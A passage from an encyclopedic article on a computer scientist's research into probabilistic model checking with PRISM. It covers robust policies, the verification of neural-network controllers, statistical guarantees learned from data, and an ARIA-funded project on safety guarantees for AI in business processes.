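Suppose the slow method's probability of losing the message, previously 0.01, may be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.03, while the probability of a retry stays at 0.29. The probability of delivery in one attempt is the remainder, between 0.68 and 0.705. The probability that the message eventually arrives is then 0.705/0.71, about 0.993, in the best case and 0.68/0.71, about 0.958, in the worst. For the fast method, this probability is still 0.978.

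A robust policy is one with the best guaranteed result over every model that the ranges allow. Here it always uses the fast method, the opposite of the earlier answer. If the loss probability really is 0.01, this policy achieves 0.978, whereas another would achieve 0.986. With these ranges, no policy can guarantee the required 0.98.

PRISM finds robust policies with a small change to its usual update. For each action, it first gives every outcome its lowest allowed probability. For the slow method these are 0.68, 0.005 and 0.29, which add up to 0.975. It then adds the remaining 0.025 to the worst outcomes first, up to their limits, so here all of it goes to "lost". Finally, it picks the action with the best result. The ranges might come from a manufacturer's tolerances or, as in much of Parker's later work, from data.

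### Checking a policy that a neural network has learned

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers that nobody can usefully read. Its inputs are often continuous, such as an angle or a speed, so no program can list the infinitely many states.

Edoardo Bacci took up this problem as Parker's doctoral student from 2017. He and Parker checked the finished network against a known model of its surroundings, without changing the training. Other researchers were restricting the training or adding a safety override.

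Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied neural networks that control faulty hardware. In one of their two benchmarks, a network pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright, and each push accidentally happens twice with probability 0.2. They divided the possible angles and speeds into rectangles and computed bounds on the network's output for each one. If the bounds didn't show that the network takes the same action everywhere in a rectangle, they cut it in half and tried again.

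Next they computed a rectangle big enough to hold every state that one push could lead to, and another for a double push. Repeating this for several rounds gave an ordinary MDP whose states are rectangles. The choice in each state is which part of the rectangle the pendulum is in. Since this is unknown, PRISM takes the worst case, so the result is an upper limit on the true probability of failure. Where the limit was too high to be useful, they split the starting rectangle and repeated the computation.

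The analysis reached seven time steps. The pendulum model began with about 160,000 states and had 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting. Analysing it took roughly 50 minutes on a desktop computer, and the second benchmark, a pole balanced on a moving cart, took about 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting range, the upper limit on the probability of failure was zero, so failure within seven steps was impossible from those states.

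This guarantee doesn't cover the eighth step. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) removed the time limit but gave up probabilities to do so. They computed the set of reachable states step by step until a step added no new states. If that set contains no bad state, the system is safe forever.

The difficulty is getting the set to stop growing. In Bacci and colleagues' cruise control benchmark, a car follows another that drives at a steady 28 metres per second. Both positions increase without end, so a set that records them never stops growing. Simple rectangles had a further problem because they treat the two positions separately, which loses the gap between the cars and makes a crash seem possible. The team designed a shape by hand that records the gap and ignores where on the road the cars are.

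With 300 seconds per network, they proved safety for all 11 networks that kept a ball bouncing and for 20 of 22 cruise controllers. When they added small errors to the car's sensor readings, they could prove safety for only 5 of the 22. The method can return "safe" or "don't know", but never "unsafe", so some of the other 17 may also have been safe. The result therefore does not establish their conclusion that few of the controllers remained safe.

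In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) returned to probabilities, this time for networks that choose at random, as the sender facing a jammer has to. Such a network gives each action a probability, which varies from state to state even inside a small region. An interval MDP can express that variation, which an ordinary MDP can't.

Suppose that in one region the cruise controller brakes with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 and otherwise accelerates, and that the later crash probability is at most 0.01 after braking and 0.20 after accelerating. The worst case is a braking probability of 0.7, which gives a limit of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.067. If the region is too coarse, the program splits it in two, perhaps into one part where the braking probability is 0.7 to 0.8 and another where it is 0.8 to 0.9. The limit for the second part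 is 0.048. Smaller regions also lead to smaller regions at the next step, which tends to lower the later limits too.

Bacci and Parker found the ranges with an optimisation program that computes the highest and lowest score the network can give each action within a region, then converted the scores into probabilities. Because this is slow, they first tried 1,000 random points in the region. If the probabilities at these points already differed by more than a set amount, they split the region immediately, along the line that best separated high probabilities from low ones. An extension of PRISM then solved the interval MDP for its worst case.

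These are some of their results. "Merging" means that the program didn't explore a region again if it lay inside an earlier one:

| Benchmark | Steps | Shape of regions | Largest spread allowed | Merging | Limit on failure probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
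| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 0.057 | 69 |

The limits are upper bounds on the probability of failure, not estimates of it, and a high limit may only mean that the regions were too big. The analysis with rectangles gave a limit of 0.63 for the ball, but one with octagons, which took three minutes longer, showed that it could not fail within 20 steps. Most of the 0.62 for cruise control also came from the coarse analysis.

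The systems were tiny for the time, with networks of two hidden layers and at most 64 neurons per layer. Bacci and Parker also needed an exact model of the environment. The horizons in the table were mostly the longest they could check within three hours, and building the interval MDP took most of the running time. On the pendulum, finer settings ran out of time. In the 2021 version of cruise control, a step lasted a tenth of a second. If the 2022 version used the same step, two and a half hours of computing covered 0.7 seconds of driving.

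## Professor at Oxford: guarantees for systems that learn, 2022 to 2026

Parker joined Oxford's Department of Computer Science in September 2022. He is a professor there and a fellow of Trinity College, and the university also lists him as Deputy Head of Department (Research).

At Birmingham, he and Bacci could verify a neural network only because they had an exact model of the pendulum or car it controlled. Most real systems have no such model, so an engineer must estimate the probabilities from records of past runs. Much of Parker's research since the move has been about what guarantees can be given for a policy when the model behind it comes from limited data.

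### From counts to a guarantee

Suppose nobody knows the message device's probabilities, and an engineer tries each method 1,000 times. The slow method delivers the message 700 times, loses it 10 times and has to retry 290 times. The obvious estimates are 0.70, 0.01 and 0.29, but another 1,000 attempts would give slightly different counts. For this device, a small error in the loss rate can turn a pass into a failure.

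Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin for each estimate. After N attempts, the true probability lies within √(ln(2/γ)/2N) of the observed fraction, except with probability γ. The device has six unknown probabilities, three for each method. To be 99% confident that all six ranges are right at once, the engineer divides the allowed 1% of error among them, so γ is 0.01/6. The ranges form an interval MDP, and its robust policy comes with a guaranteed probability of delivery. If the observed fractions happen to equal the true probabilities, the guarantees are:

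| Attempts per method | Margin | Guarantee, fast method | Guarantee, slow method | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.914 | 0.902 | Fast |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.958 | 0.959 | Slow |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.972 | 0.978 | Slow |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.976 | 0.983 | Slow |

With little data, the robust policy uses the fast method, because the slow one needs more attempts and each attempt might carry the extra risk of loss. The slow method's true value is 0.986 throughout, but the engineer needs more than 100,000 attempts per method to guarantee 0.98, and a million is enough. Hoeffding's margin is also wider than it needs to be, since it is the same for a probability of 0.01 as for one of 0.5. In later papers, Parker and his co-authors used tighter intervals designed for counts of successes.

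Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, turned this into a loop. Their program computes a robust policy and its worst-case guarantee from the current ranges. If the guarantee is too low, the program collects more runs, updates the ranges and recomputes the policy. The user can stop at any time and still have a policy with a guarantee. While collecting data, the program instead assumes the most favourable probabilities the ranges allow, which leads it to try promising actions for which it has little data.

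The team also tried another way of setting the ranges. It starts with a range of 0.0001 to 0.9999, which assumes almost nothing, and counts that range as worth 5 to 10 earlier observations when averaging it with new data. After ten attempts with seven deliveries, one loss and two retries, the range for delivery is 0.35 to 0.85. Hoeffding's range for the same data, at the confidence used above, is about 0.1 to 1. The narrower range has no stated confidence, so it isn't a guarantee in the same sense. If new data fall outside the current range, the program gives that range less weight, and the range can move or widen again.

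In tests on six small benchmarks, Suilen and colleagues found that these updating ranges led to the best policy first, though on some benchmarks Hoeffding's did about as well. Planning with single estimates instead of ranges often overestimated how well the policy would perform. In one test an agent moved along a chain of 30 states. One action advanced it with probability 0.95 and otherwise sent it back to the start, and another reversed those probabilities. Partway through, the researchers swapped the two actions' probabilities. Of the methods they compared, only the updating ranges found the best policy both before and after the swap. They left Hoeffding's ranges out of this test because that guarantee assumes an environment that never changes. Both kinds of range require knowing in advance which steps between states are possible.

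### A drone on a day nobody has seen

The wind a drone flies in changes from day to day. A drone that guarded against every possible wind would be far too cautious, and nobody knows exactly how often each kind of wind occurs. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) looked for a level of performance that a policy reaches on nearly all days. Yannik Schnitzer had become Parker's doctoral student in October 2023, and Alessandro Abate is his colleague at Oxford. They presented the work in May 2025 at TACAS, where Parker had helped introduce PRISM in 2002.

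Each day's weather gives a different MDP. The method has three steps:

1. Sample 600 days in simulation and use half of them to learn a policy.
2. On each of the other 300 days, record up to a million flights, build an interval MDP from them and compute the policy's worst-case chance of success.
3. Take the lowest of the 300 results as the guaranteed level, and bound the chance that a new day will be worse.

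The last step would be short if the 300 results were exact. The chance that 300 sampled days include none of the worst 1.5% of all days is 0.985³⁰⁰, or about 1%. If they do include one, the lowest result comes from one of those worst days, so at most 1.5% of all days can be worse than that. But each result is a lower limit estimated from flights, with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The three researchers proved a version of the argument that tolerates a few wrong limits among the 300, which here raises the bound from 1.5% to 2.7%.

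The drone's policy had a guaranteed probability of 0.71 of reaching its target without hitting an obstacle. With 99% confidence, the actual probability falls below this level on at most 2.7% of days. When Schnitzer and colleagues tested the policy on 1,000 new days, the probability fell below 0.71 on 0.3% of them. A user who wants a higher guarantee can discard the worst five results, which may raise the guaranteed level but increases the 2.7% bound to 5.2%.

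The guarantee is accurate, but a drone that fails on 29% of its flights on a bad day is hardly safe. The guarantee also assumes that future days come from the same mix of weather as the sampled ones, so the 2.7% no longer applies if the operator moves the drone to a windier city.

### Getting more from the same data

A large model has many unknown probabilities, and each needs its own data and share of the allowed error, so a useful guarantee may take an enormous number of runs. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) reduced that number for systems made of parts. In a network of computers, for example, a machine's chance of failing might depend only on its own condition and that of its neighbours. The learner then needs only one set of ranges for each machine and situation, instead of one for every combination of conditions across the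 network.

The ranges for the parts are hard to put back together. Suppose machine A fails with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and machine B, independently, with one between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the limits gives these ranges:

| Outcome | Lowest probability | Highest probability | A combination the ranges allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Only A fails | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
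| Only B fails | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Neither fails | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The probabilities in the last column add up to 1 and all fall within their ranges, but they give B a failure probability of 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, well above its limit of 0.3. A planner that multiplies ranges like this, as PRISM did, protects the system against cases that can't occur, so its guarantees are lower than they need to be.

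The worst case always lies at some combination of the parts' extreme values. A program can find it exactly by trying every combination, but there may be far too many to try. The researchers instead added simple constraints that link the outcomes. If A fails with probability p of at least 0.2 and B with probability q of at least 0.1, then (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives a lower limit on pq, the chance that both fail, in terms of p and q separately. The other limits give three similar constraints. Together, the four constraints rule out the combination in the table, and a standard optimisation program can handle them quickly.

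On a model of two aircraft avoiding a collision, with 11,153 states, the exact method took 42 minutes and guaranteed a success probability of 0.73. Multiplying ranges took 6 seconds but guaranteed only 0.65. The linked constraints took 44 seconds and guaranteed 0.73.

The reduction in data was larger. Without using the structure, the researchers needed a million simulated runs to reach a given guarantee on the aircraft task. They reached the same guarantee with 100,000 runs by multiplying ranges and with 60,000 by using the linked constraints, all at 99.99% confidence. However, the user has to know the structure. If two parts that the model treats as independent fail together, as computers sharing a power supply might, the guarantee does not hold.

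Sometimes the dependence between probabilities is known and useful. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) consider a Mars rover that communicates over two satellite channels of unknown reliability, a and b. Its chance of getting a message through is a known mixture of the two that varies with its position. Suppose the chance is 0.9a + 0.1b in one place and 0.1a + 0.9b in another, and data put the first between 0.80 and 0.84 and the second between 0.60 and 0.64. Where the mixture is half and half, the chance is the average of these two, so it must lie between 0.70 and 0.74, even if the rover has never been there. Finding the best robust policy is extremely hard in general when probabilities are linked in this way, so the researchers use looser ranges that are easier to compute with and still safe.

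### Certifying a policy by running it

A simulated walking robot has infinitely many states, so nobody can estimate its probabilities one by one. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier, Parker and Abate (2026) used no model and instead ran the finished policy many times, so their method works however the policy was trained. The paper appeared in July 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

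Their simplest example is an agent that has to take five steps to reach a goal. At each step it may slip, which ends the run, and the probability of slipping varies by task. If the agent slips with probability 0.05, it succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. The tester doesn't know these probabilities and sees only, say, 774 successes in 1,000 runs. From that count, the tester can be 99.99% confident that the true probability of success is at least about 0.72. If the user requires 0.7, the agent passes this task.

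The tester repeats this for many tasks and counts how many the agent passes. A theorem similar to the drone one then uses the count to guarantee that the agent will meet the requirement on at least a certain share of new tasks. The guarantee allows for the limited number of tasks and for errors in the limits computed from the runs. At the confidence levels in the main experiments, an agent that passes 250 out of 250 tasks is guaranteed to meet the requirement on at least about 94% of new ones. Guaranteeing 99% takes more than a thousand tasks, even if the agent passes them all.

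Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated walking and running robots whose mass and size varied, and on an agent that follows temporal-logic instructions about which zones to visit and which to avoid. They estimated the true shares from ten million runs in each environment. The guaranteed shares never exceeded these estimates, and were closest to them for requirements that the policy met on most tasks. On a small grid with two slippery bridges, the method gave tighter guarantees than the one behind the drone example, using the same 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each. The older method got much worse on a larger grid because it had more transitions to learn, but the new method's results did not get much worse.

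Bacci and Parker's bounds covered every state in a region, but only for small networks and a few time steps. The new guarantees apply to much more complicated systems but are statistical, and they depend on some assumptions:

- The tasks in the test are independent draws from the same distribution as the tasks the policy will meet in use.
- The policy stays as it was during the test.
- If a task has no time limit, the score so far must be a safe lower limit on the final score. Success at reaching a goal qualifies, since later events can't undo it.

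The guarantees also concern the average result on a task, not any single run. That suits a warehouse robot, which can fail occasionally as long as it moves enough goods over a month, but is less suitable for a medical decision that a doctor makes once. Running 250 tasks 1,000 times each takes 250,000 runs, which usually requires a simulator. The caveat in Parker's thesis about inaccurate models then applies to the simulator.

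### Games with uncertain probabilities

In PRISM-games, too, users had to supply exact probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) removed this requirement for games in which players move at the same time. In the earlier example of the sender and the jammer, channel A might deliver the message with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and channel B with a probability between 0.5 and 0.65. The sender assumes the lowest values and uses A with probability 0.38. This guarantees a delivery probability of at least 0.31, down from 0.36 when the exact probabilities were known.

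When the players' goals are not directly opposed, the worst case is less obvious. He and Parker take it to be the one where the players' total payoff is lowest. They also require an equilibrium to remain one whatever the true probabilities are. Sometimes no such equilibrium exists, since a player's best strategy under one set of probabilities may not be best under another. For directly opposed players, checking a game with probability ranges took about as much computation as checking one with exact probabilities.

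Parker lists 14 papers for 2025 and 2026. Apart from those above and a survey, they include one on learning temporal-logic requirements from examples of a system's behaviour, one on reinforcement learning with timed tasks, and two on robots that must cover every part of a grid. A 2025 paper with Syyeda Zainab Fatmi, Stefan Kiefer and Franck van Breugel won a distinguished paper award at CAV, a major verification conference. It presents a robust way to decide which states of a Markov chain behave alike.

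### The 2024 tool award

Most of this research uses PRISM. Version 4.8, released in July 2023, gave ordinary users support for interval MDPs and better ways to generate policies. On 10 April 2024, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker received the Test-of-Time Tool Award for PRISM from ETAPS, a group of European software conferences that includes TACAS. Parker called PRISM "a focal point of my research career" in the University of Oxford's *Academic team behind preeminent software tool recognised with ETAPS award*.

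According to PRISM's own notice of the award, more than 850 papers had been written about the tool, its applications and projects built on it, up from almost 500 in 2016. That count includes the developers' own papers. The notice also lists three industrial users: Fujitsu for cloud computing, Honeywell for fault-tolerant designs and TRW Automotive for airbag safety. Three companies are few for a tool of that age, so PRISM's influence seems to be mainly academic.

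The committee praised PRISM for showing that probabilistic model checking is feasible and easy to use, according to the citation in ETAPS's *Rance Cleaveland Test-of-Time Tool Award*. It credited Oxford with 25 years of development but overlooked Birmingham, where Parker wrote the first version and later spent another decade. It also counted 18 code contributors. The next two winners, CBMC and cvc5, had 162 and 111, so PRISM depends on an unusually small group for such a widely used tool.

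### Business processes and AI safety

In April 2025 Parker announced a project with Nobuko Yoshida, another Oxford computer scientist, under Safeguarded AI, a programme with £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Nine teams were to develop ways of giving AI systems numerical safety guarantees in particular industries. Yoshida and Parker chose business processes, which are fixed sequences of steps such as those for approving a loan. Companies increasingly use AI to analyse and automate these processes. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, the team planned to model such processes with probabilities, analyse the automated systems with PRISM and evaluate them against safety benchmarks, working with industry.

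In a joint statement there, the two professors said that ARIA was making room for "rigorous, formal approaches to AI safety". They aimed to offer "quantitative guarantees" that would help organisations use AI safely in their business processes.

ARIA has since cancelled a planned £18 million award for developing the machine learning at the programme's core, and merged the part that included the business-process project into a new one on applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the revised programme and lists a project of Yoshida's on specifying protocols for distributed systems, but not the one with Parker. It is unclear whether the project with Parker continued in its original form. ARIA also part-funded the drone and aircraft papers through two other projects, one of them led by Abate.

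Parker's other public remarks on AI are about verification too. On his University of Oxford page, he says he is particularly interested in "establishing the correctness and robustness of AI-based systems". *Probabilistic Model Checking: Applications and Trends*, a 2025 survey he wrote with Kwiatkowska and Norman, describes a "clear trend" from checking finished systems towards generating policies that are correct from the start. It also describes growing links with planning and reinforcement learning, and lists components that use machine learning as a further challenge for verification. The survey doesn't discuss whether advanced AI could escape human control or how governments should regulate it.
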